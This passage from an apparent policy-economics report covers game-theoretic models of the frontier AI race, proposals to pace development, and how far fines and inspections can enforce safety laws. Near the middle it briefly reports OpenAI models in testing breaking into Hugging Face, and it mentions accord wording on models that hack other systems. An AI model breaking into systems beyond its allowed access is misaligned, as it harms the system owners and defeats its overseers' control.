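V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, which is one half in the calibration. A common rule settles where V = r.

| | Part of its own hazard that a developer counts | Value of a month at which research settles | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
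|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | one third | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | all | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Race without the contest | one third | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff lasts 69 months under the common rule and 55 months without the contest. Progress continues even when just 0.06% of computing power goes to research, because total computing power keeps growing.

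This common rule sets the pace that maximizes the developers' joint profits. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit customers would get from earlier AI, so the public could want something quite different. It corresponds to s = 0.4 in the running example, where the developers choose together.

### Dividing the gap between the two forces

A common rule reduces risk by 69 percentage points, but the model does not yield a single figure for how much of that reduction is due to competition between developers.

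Removing both the contest and the hazard externality lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, and the contest's share of that 69-point drop depends on which is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the chance falls to 12%, which is 63 points, or 91% of the drop. If the hazard externality is removed first, by making each developer count all the danger that its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the drop. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65%.

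The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard needs a fall in H three times as large to justify the same sacrifice, so the externality triples the pull of both the contest and discounting. In the running example, however, the forces add, so removing the contest lowers the risk by one percentage point whether or not the developers count each other's losses.

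Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8%. The contest explains 69% of the gap if it is removed before the externality and 20% if it is removed after. The average of the two is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

Much of this change comes from the method of fitting. The calibration always assumes 50% research, so the contest has to account for whatever part of the race's hurdle discounting and the externality can't. When the race carries a 75% risk, slowing down is so valuable that the contest has to account for 7.5 of the hurdle's 8.25 points. When the risk is 25%, the hurdle is about 1.7 points and the contest accounts for about one.

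If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, discounting and the externality alone would push developers past 50% research, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks below that threshold, at 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably expects the right figure for a full-speed takeoff to be higher than such general estimates. But developers act on their own beliefs. If the people running a developer think the risk is 8%, they may race hard even without much of a prize for coming first, and a policy that shrank the prize would do little to slow them.

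### What would slow the race

One careful developer can't do much by itself. If it cuts capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a common rule at the same level would achieve. The rivals slow down only because of the size of the prize relative to what each developer keeps if it loses. At the calibrated values, they wouldn't respond to a very small act of restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitment. In their model, if a firm can convincingly bind itself to a safer pace, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

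| Measure in Gan's model | Capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One developer cuts research to 0.06% | 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| Every developer puts 25% into safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 6% |
| Full and immediate openness | 0.06% | 6% |

Requiring developers to put a share of their computing power into safety reduces risk, but they undo some of the benefit. When the required share is 25%, each developer puts all the rest into capability research, because a safer industry makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4.1% when the same requirement is combined with a common rule on research. Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. At 1.25 times the baseline productivity,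 the risk is 66%, rather than the 63% it would be if they kept their old pace.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, these four steps can lower risk by improving safety effort, but they would not reduce each developer's incentive to hurry, even if they were written into law.

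If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the race would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would move the whole industry's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion, and the developer would weigh the two as a common rule does. Publication would have to be complete and immediate, since a delay of a few months would give the publisher a head start and private research would bring the race back. The model also leaves out foreign developers, who would read the findings too. The result is therefore more useful as an explanation of why secrecy feeds the race than as a recommendation to publish everything.

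Having fewer developers also slows the race. Two developers would use 11% of their computing power for capability research and face a 53% risk, while four or five would use the maximum of 95% and face an 81% risk. Here each developer's computing power stays the same as others join, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms, so the models' agreement doesn't depend on either assumption. In a variant where each developer's research carries a fixed amount of danger, the research share doesn't necessarily rise as developers join, but total risk still rises as their number grows from one to five.

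### Where the calibration breaks down

The model cannot be fitted to takeoffs that would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no strength of contest then makes 50% research an equilibrium. With a nine-month takeoff, the same 75% risk is spread over half the time, so an extra month of exposure raises H by 0.064 instead of 0.026. The gain from added knowledge barely changes. A developer whose rivals choose 50% would then do better either by almost stopping or by racing at the 95% ceiling. If the contest keeps its baseline strength, all three developers race at the ceiling and the risk is 77%.

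The fit also fails if the risk after a 12-month pause would still be above about 49%, or if more than roughly 79% of the danger comes from the existence of powerful models rather than from building better ones. When safety research is half as productive as in the baseline, Gan's search finds no equilibrium in which all three developers behave the same way.

The model's results are fairly stable when one input is varied at a time. Across these checks, removing the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, twice the baseline, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and leaves a 4% risk. But the checks all use the same model, which fixes safety effort during the race and excludes revenue from customers along the way, so they can't show that real developers respond to risk as the formula requires.

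Developers in the model also pick one research share and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed as they watch each other, and under some conditions both hold back.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition pushes firms to improve their products, and safety is often part of a product's quality. *Racing to the precipice* itself includes cases where competition does no harm. Every team chooses complete safety if μ is at least e × n, which means that skill matters much more than the small lead a team could gain by skimping on safety.

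Adding teams can even reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then have a reason to skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 4.7% chance of disaster with two teams and 4.0% with five. But at μ = 3, the chance rises from about 8% with two teams to 17% with five.

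*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may deploy AI too early or too late. A first-mover advantage can lead to premature deployment, which becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. A firm may also wait too long so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. Waiting for this reason makes sense only for accidents that the industry survives and can study.

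How much competition limits safety depends on which harm a developer is trying to prevent. Customers notice an assistant that deletes their files or leaks their data, and they can move to another supplier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many such accidents, because work on safety is hard to separate from work on quality. This pressure varies, however, because a developer's commercial strategy can raise or lower users' demand for safety, as CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out.

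The case is much weaker for rare catastrophes. A customer can't tell from using a model whether it carries a 2% or an 8% chance of causing one, and spending more to lower that chance makes little visible difference to the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that frontier companies are neglecting research into these risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Such reports don't measure how much testing the firms would do without rivals, but the race models do predict rushed tests.

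## When rival developers can slow down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking developers that can respond to each other will hold back without a regulator. They find that this depends mainly on how dangerous racing is, and that more danger makes restraint easier to sustain.

### Racing and pacing

Each developer picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.6, safety knowledge takes 20 months to catch up with a year of full-speed development.

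There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk of catastrophe at any moment stays constant or rises as the developer moves further past the threshold, and a catastrophe permanently ends both developers' profits. Pausing doesn't make existing models safe, because the risk lasts until safety knowledge catches up.

Each unit of capability a developer gains raises its profits by α, and each unit its rival gains lowers them by a smaller amount, β. If both advance by one unit, each one's profits rise by α − β. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means developing at speed g, which keeps a developer exactly level with the safety threshold.

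Suppose the developers are tied at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. A stream of profits that grows at rate x and is discounted at rate y is worth 1/(y − x) for each dollar of current yearly profit. Racing makes profits grow faster, but the developers must also discount for the chance that they won't survive to collect them. With an ordinary discount rate r:

value of joint racing = 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

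value of joint pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that pacing gives up. If g = 0.6 and α − β = 0.10, the hazard must be at least 0.04, or about a 4% chance of catastrophe per year, for joint pacing to be worth as much as joint racing. At a discount rate of 15%, each dollar of current profit is worth $11.11 under joint pacing. Under joint racing, it is worth $12.50 if the hazard is 0.03 and $9.09 if the hazard is 0.06.

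The cutoff is much higher in a boom. If full-speed progress doubled profits every year, α − β would be 0.69 and pacing would pay only at a hazard of at least 0.28, about a 24% chance of catastrophe per year. This estimate is rough because the formulas hold only when the discount rate exceeds the growth rate, and no firm doubles its profits forever. The formulas also leave out everyone else's losses.

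### What one developer can gain alone

Two developers can both prefer to slow down together and still race. When both slow down, each loses α(1 − g) in growth because its own progress is slower, but gets back β(1 − g) because its rival is slower too. A developer that slows down alone loses α(1 − g) and gets nothing back.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore find two cutoffs. They look for equilibria in which each developer's speed depends only on the current positions of the two developers and the threshold, and neither developer could gain by changing its plan from any position. The last column below uses α = 0.25 and β = 0.15.

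| Hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; tied developers at the threshold can't pace forever | Below 0.04 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing | Above 0.10 |

If the hazard rises with the gap, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

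Below the lower cutoff, any agreement to pace forever breaks down. The hazard depends on the more advanced developer, so a developer that races alone faces the same hazard as it would if both raced, and earns at least as much. Each developer can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, which is higher than the value of pacing, whatever its rival does.

When the effective hazard is between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Tied developers would each get 0.40 per unit of current profit from pacing together and 0.345 from racing. But a developer with a small lead over a rival that always races would get 0.3396 if it paced until the rival caught up and then resumed racing, and 0.3448 if it raced from the start. The difference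 is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the leader alone determines the hazard until the rival catches up.

In the middle range, developers can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone departs from it. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium there. This works in a model where every developer sees what the others do, but in the real world a false alarm could start the race that the threat was meant to prevent.

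Cooperation can also be unsafe, because developers that trust one another may use that trust to raise profits. When r + λ is less than α, as in the example at a hazard of 0.06, there is an equilibrium in which the developers take turns at risky development above the threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

A pact that would have held early on may be unattainable later. With a hazard of 0.06 and a discount rate of 15%, tied developers already above the threshold will pause if safety can catch up within about 22 months. If it would take longer, they race permanently. Faster safety research helps, since raising g from 0.6 to 0.8 halves both cutoffs.

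### Models that rivals can't see

A developer usually has stronger models in-house than the ones it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, when rivals first see it. A developer that secretly races for the length of the lag builds a lead of L × (1 − g), which its rival can't close if both race afterwards.

In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Applied to the example, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of 11 months at a hazard of 0.045, 23 months at 0.05 and about four years at 0.06. These limits are long because profits in the example change slowly. If the discount rate, the hazard and the effects of capability on profits were all ten times as large, the limits would be a tenth as long, and the shortest would be about five weeks.

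Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company. Their analysis probably understates the problem. It treats a hidden AI model as harmless until deployment, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

### A catastrophe that deters nobody

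David Tan reaches a much bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy an AI that will dominate every field, and the game ends as soon as one of them deploys.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player $500 billion. If V is the value of the prize in billions of dollars and the winner takes all of it, the expected payoffs are:

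deploying first = 0.9V − 50 − 10

letting the rival deploy = −50

The shared loss of $50 billion cancels out, as in the earlier race example, so deploying first is better whenever V is above $11.1 billion. But it makes a profit only when V is above $66.7 billion. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where a player deploys at an expected loss because letting its rival deploy would be worse. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. If the damage doubles, the lower limit stays at $11.1 billion and the upper one rises to $122 billion.

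A player that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to deploy. Suppose it thinks that its own AI has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival's has 15%. Preventing the rival from deploying would then avoid $25 billion in losses, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if its AI earned nothing.

The two models differ in what they assume happens when a player holds back. In Tan's, the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. If V is $40 billion, a player loses $24 billion by deploying and $50 billion by letting its rival deploy, but nothing if neither deploys. A player that is confident its rival will wait should therefore wait too. The risk of catastrophe doesn't cancel out of that player's decision, because waiting avoids it. Tan rules this case out by assuming that the race is already under way and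 that the rival will accelerate by default.

There is a reasonable case for that assumption. If both players expect V to rise above $66.7 billion, each expects the other to deploy at that point and wants to deploy just before it does. The same fear applies to the moment before that, so restraint can break down at earlier and earlier points, back into the suicide region. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the race has no end point. A lead raises profits, but the follower stays in business and can retaliate.

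Whether rival developers can slow down together depends mainly on whether one of them can win permanently. The market so far looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, with several developers near the frontier and customers who can switch between them. Tan's model might better describe the final stage of the race, and developers that expect such an ending may behave accordingly well before they reach it.

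The models also differ on whether openness helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's internal progress makes pacing easier. In Tan's, this holds while nobody is close to deployment, but near the end, a player that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan proposes combining verification with a share of the prize for the loser. In the invented case, a guaranteed share of about 45% would raise the value at which players deploy from $11.1 billion to $122 billion, the point where deployment starts to benefit the two players jointly.

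### Could self-interest lead states to a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states trying to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state can either race, or pause to make its AI completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Racing improves a state's odds of winning against a rival that pauses.

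Here the shared harm of a catastrophe still matters when a state decides whether to pause, because the outcome depends on how careful the winner was, and a state that pauses and still wins has prevented a disaster.

Their formulas give exact cutoffs for two equally capable states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about who would win with a given lead. If the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those cutoffs, each pauses only if it expects the other to, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the cutoffs to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less attractive when it is less likely to decide the outcome.

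When one state is clearly ahead, with an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, it pauses alone once the cost passes about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing because cutting corners is its best chance of winning, and it pauses too only when the cost passes about 3.6.

The pause in this model is more attractive than a real one would be, because if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence without risk. The states also choose only once and don't have to check that the other has paused. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that fear of losing control is growing. But a government can worry about AI and still put supremacy first, and Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. The US-China talks of autumn 2026 produced no published limit on development.

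### What developers have done so far

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. This is roughly what the models predict for a developer in the middle range. Such a developer would want to slow down together with its rivals, but slowing down alone would hurt it and achieve little (about a quarter of what a common rule would, on Gan's estimate). However, a company that only wanted to be first might also have dropped its commitments and then endorsed a common rule that did not yet exist.

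On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In these models a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race, so the warnings are consistent with the racing. But if Anthropic led the race and believed the hazard was above the upper cutoff, under these models it would hold back alone. Its conduct suggests that it either believes the hazard is lower or doesn't think a lead would last long enough to make restraint worthwhile.

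The White House accord of September 2026 gave developers a chance to coordinate. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The "super intelligence" in its name is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, give the document a different title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is almost certainly the same document, since Duball describes the same six signatories, White House meeting and four points, with nearly identical wording about models that hack into other systems.

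The voluntary White House AI safety accord carries no penalties, though Duball quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding". It makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which is nearly the opposite of a common rule. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies that signed already followed several of the accord's practices. They therefore gave up little by signing, and their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a limit on how fast they develop AI.

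The accord might still help a little. Tied developers in the middle range mainly need a reason to expect restraint from one another, and the regular meetings the companies agreed to hold to set standards could provide one. The outside audits could shorten the lag before rivals learn of secret progress, but only if somebody passes the findings on, because the auditors Mascellino describes report to a committee of the company's own board.

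*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start" and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start. The text does mention possible future laws.

### Binding limits on pace

Under a binding limit, rivals would rely on enforcement instead of trusting each other. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers the most detailed set of options. It proposes starting with simple limits and moving to better but more demanding ones. Amodei and OpenAI made their own proposals in November 2026.

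| Proposal | Limit | What somebody would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | That no training is going on |
| AI Futures Project: fixed shares | For example, at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | That customer use is genuine and developers don't train on the data it produces |
| AI Futures Project: older models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago can help with AI research | Which of a model's tasks count as AI research |
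| AI Futures Project: risk cap | For example, less than a 1% existential risk per company per month | The future risk from each company's plans |
| Amodei: waiting period | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Which models are "much stronger", and whether staff used them early |
| OpenAI: evolving limits | AI may exceed human ability only up to an agreed level until developers show adequate safeguards for the next | How capable a model is, and whether the safeguards are adequate |

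A pause is the easiest of these options to enforce, but developers could still make progress during one. They could stockpile training data to use afterward, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

If developers reserve a fixed share of their computing power for safety research, inspectors don't have to judge whether a piece of research improves safety or capability, which most of them could not do. The AI Futures Project would have developers publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A developer that used this computing power to improve capability would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers may keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid giving them away, so the AI Futures Project would begin with a share of about 5% and allow some redactions.

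Fixed shares and the nine-month rule also slow development regardless of how dangerous it is at the time. Most of the extra time from fixed shares comes early, when models are weaker, although an extra month is worth more near the end. A risk cap would slow developers only when slowing down reduced risk, and would reward them for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But it would also be the hardest to enforce, because outside assessors would need the access of an employee and would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for a lower estimate. The proposed 1% cap is also very high. The AI Futures Project compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

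Amodei proposed the waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) as part of a law that would also require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause. If a new generation of models normally takes six months and the wait stops all progress, development would run at between two thirds and three quarters of full speed. In practice, older models would keep working on the next generation during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller. If safety knowledge advances at 0.6 of full speed, as in the earlier example, the wait would not slow development enough for safety knowledge to keep up.

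Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a ban on self-improving AI could work without an enforceable definition. For example, it is unclear whether the ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. The waiting period and the nine-month rule have the same problem. Lorica thinks catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new regulation, but he finds short delays for safety testing reasonable. He is less convinced by rules that would keep a model in public use for three to nine months before it could help with internal research, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a lab's own tools.

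OpenAI's proposal comes closest to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, since developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want developers to agree on the limits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers already disagree about how to measure capability. Without a measure they all accept, none could tell whether a rival had passed the limit, and the threat to resume racing would be a much weaker deterrent.

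### Do limits protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh note other critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The suspicion is reasonable because, in the middle range, both developers earn more by pacing than by racing, so they would have a commercial reason to ask for a limit even if they cared nothing about safety. A cartel might also want its members to agree to release better products more slowly.

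A limit on frontier development restricts the leader first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader at the threshold may have to slow down while its rival develops at full speed and catches up. Similarly, a waiting period for the strongest models mostly delays the company that has them, while a newcomer with weaker models can carry on as before. An incumbent seeking protection would do better with rules that burden every developer, such as audits that small developers struggle to afford or a licence that officials can refuse.

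Government discretion is also a danger. The AI Futures Project points out that limits on computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies, whereas a government could use subjective risk assessments against a company it disliked. Presumably it could also use them to favour one. The charge of protecting incumbents is therefore weakest against crude rules that hold every frontier developer to the same share of computing power, and strongest against the risk cap. Yet the risk cap could in principle be the best-targeted limit.

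## How much safety fines and inspections can enforce

Developers obey a limit only if breaking it costs them more than complying. How much safety a government can enforce therefore depends on the size of its penalties and how often it catches violations.

### When a penalty deters

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a calculated choice. Someone who calculates this way obeys a rule if the probability of a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by secretly skipping some tests. A 10% chance of a $600 million fine would deter it, because the expected fine is $60 million, but a 10% chance of a $400 million fine would not, because the expected fine is only $40 million.

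Inspectors cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so it seems a government could save money by employing very few inspectors and threatening enormous fines. A 1% chance of a $6 billion fine has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of a $600 million fine.

Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law, showed in the 1980s that larger fines can't always make up for a low chance of detection, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. If a developer with $2 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of a $6 billion fine, its expected loss is only $20 million, so it will skip safety tests that cost more than that. Once a fine exceeds the developer's assets, only a better chance of detection adds to deterrence. Legislators usually set fines well below that level, partly because a regulator with imperfect evidence will sometimes fine a developer that did nothing wrong.

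### The highest enforceable standard

The developer in the running example chooses a safety effort of 0.2 when left alone, and a standard of s costs it 500(s − 0.2)² million dollars more than that choice. Let F be the fine in millions of dollars and p the chance that the regulator catches a violation and makes the fine stick. The developer complies as long as the extra cost is no more than pF, so:

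highest enforceable standard = 0.2 + √(pF/500)

| Fine ($ million) | Chance of detection | Expected fine ($ million) | Highest enforceable standard | Chance of catastrophe | Everyone's expected total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.22 | 7.8% | 648 |
| 450 | 20% | 90 | 0.62 | 3.8% | 495 |
| 450 | 40% | 180 | 0.8 | 2% | 480 |

California's maximum fine is $1 million, while the EU's would be $450 million for a developer with $15 billion in annual revenue. The detection rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for AI developers.

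The distance a regulator can enforce between the standard and the developer's own choice grows with the square root of the expected fine, so doubling the distance requires quadrupling the expected fine. In this example, raising the fine from $1 million to $450 million saves the public $153 million. Doubling the chance of detection after that saves only another $15 million, so the extra inspections are worth at most $15 million per developer. They would be worth more if a catastrophe cost more than the assumed $8 billion.

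Competition lowers all three standards. With the one rival described earlier, the formula starts from 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the standards become 0.12, 0.52 and 0.7.

The chance of detection is the chance that a regulator examines the right developer, recognises the violation and wins in court. If the probabilities of these steps are 50%, 50% and 80%, they multiply to 20%. Examining every developer would double that to 40%. A regulator could realistically examine all five to ten frontier firms, whereas a tax office can't examine millions of taxpayers. Recognising the violation is probably harder than examining every firm.

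Delay also weakens a fine. If appeals postponed the $450 million payment by five years, a developer that discounts the future at 15% a year would treat it like a $224 million fine due today. With a 20% chance of detection, the highest enforceable standard would fall from 0.62 to 0.5.

### When the law asks for more than it can enforce

Suppose a legislature raises the standard from 0.62 to 0.8 but changes neither the fine nor the chance of detection. Compliance now costs the developer $180 million, while cheating costs it an expected $90 million in fines, so it cheats. The fine is the same for small and large violations, so the developer has no reason to stop at 0.62 and goes back to 0.2. The stricter law therefore raises the chance of a catastrophe from 3.8% to 8% and costs the public $165 million.

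A fine that grows with the violation would reduce the risk somewhat. If the expected fine rose evenly from zero at 0.8 to $90 million at 0.2, the developer would choose 0.35, leaving a risk of 6.5%. That is lower than 8%, but still much higher than the risk under a flat fine tied to the more modest standard.

Developers face different compliance costs, so they would stop complying one at a time as a law became stricter. Those with the most to gain from cheating would stop first, and their models may also be the ones that most need the tests.

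### What the American laws can charge

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it. The developer in the example, with revenue of $15 billion a year, earns that much in about 35 minutes. The leading developers now take in tens of billions a year. To hold the example's developer at 0.8 with a 20% chance of detection, California would have to threaten it with the maximum penalty for 900 separate violations.

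The fine can still enforce duties that are cheap to meet. Anyone can see when a developer hasn't published a required document, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and a developer that already has a safety framework can publish it for much less than $1 million. In an October 2026 report comparing the California, New York and Illinois laws, the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Judging by the size of their fines, these laws can enforce little more than transparency.

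Costly safety effort is harder to enforce under SB 53 because the developer writes its own standard. It must comply with its published framework, but it can weaken that framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the example could write a framework that requires 0.2 and comply at no extra cost.

Bad publicity may deter a developer more than the fine does. If a lawsuit by the state also cost the developer $100 million in lost customers, the highest enforceable standard would rise from 0.22 to 0.4. However, SB 53 keeps much of the relevant information private, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the annual summaries leave out company names. SB 53 does more to help detection, by protecting staff who assess or manage the gravest risks when they report a danger or a violation. Developers with revenue of $500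 million or less must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to those above that figure.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment cut its maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's first violation can now cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The cut matters less than it might seem, because even a $30 million fine would have enforced only 0.31 in the example.

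Illinois modelled its law closely on California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, which could make violations easier to detect. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and people who are harmed can't sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

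U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The bill would also create an AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Highest standard it could enforce in the example, with 20% detection |
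|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.22 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 0.23 |
| New York before the amendment, later violations | $30 million | 0.31 |
| Schatz-Warner bill, one violation lasting a year | $91 million | 0.39 |
| EU, for a developer with revenue of $15 billion | $450 million | 0.62 |

A daily penalty is useful against hidden violations, because the fine grows for as long as the developer conceals them. It only weakly deters brief violations, since a developer that skips a month of testing before a release would owe at most about $7.5 million.

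### What the EU can charge

The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a fixed sum, a percentage keeps up with a growing industry. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, and a 12% chance of detection would be enough to enforce 0.8 if its safety costs were no higher than those of the developer in the example. They would probably be higher, because a larger company loses more sales from a delay.

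The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or a scientific panel raises an alert. The Office can ask for source code and bring in independent experts (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can also interview a company's staff (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, Associated Press).

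Developers face a fine for refusing a request or giving a misleading answer, even if they have broken no other rule. Without this fine, a developer with something to hide could refuse without penalty. The Office can always see a refusal, and the fine of up to $450 million is far more than the $90 million that the developer in the example expects to pay for a hidden violation. Lying is less risky than refusing, because the Office has to discover the lie.

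*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Suppose losing the European market would cost the developer $2 billion, and the developer sees a 5% chance of this if the Commission catches a violation. The threat would add $100 million to the effective fine and raise the highest enforceable standard from 0.62 to 0.67. The effect would be much larger only if developers believed the Commission would use the power often, even though a withdrawal would also hurt European customers.

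It is less clear what a developer must do to avoid a fine. Martino Lena points out that the EU's Code of Practice specifies the steps at which developers should disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. The Code is also voluntary, and neither it nor the Commission's guidelines on incidents bind the courts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A developer could therefore argue in court that its own reading was reasonable, which makes the court less likely to uphold a fine.

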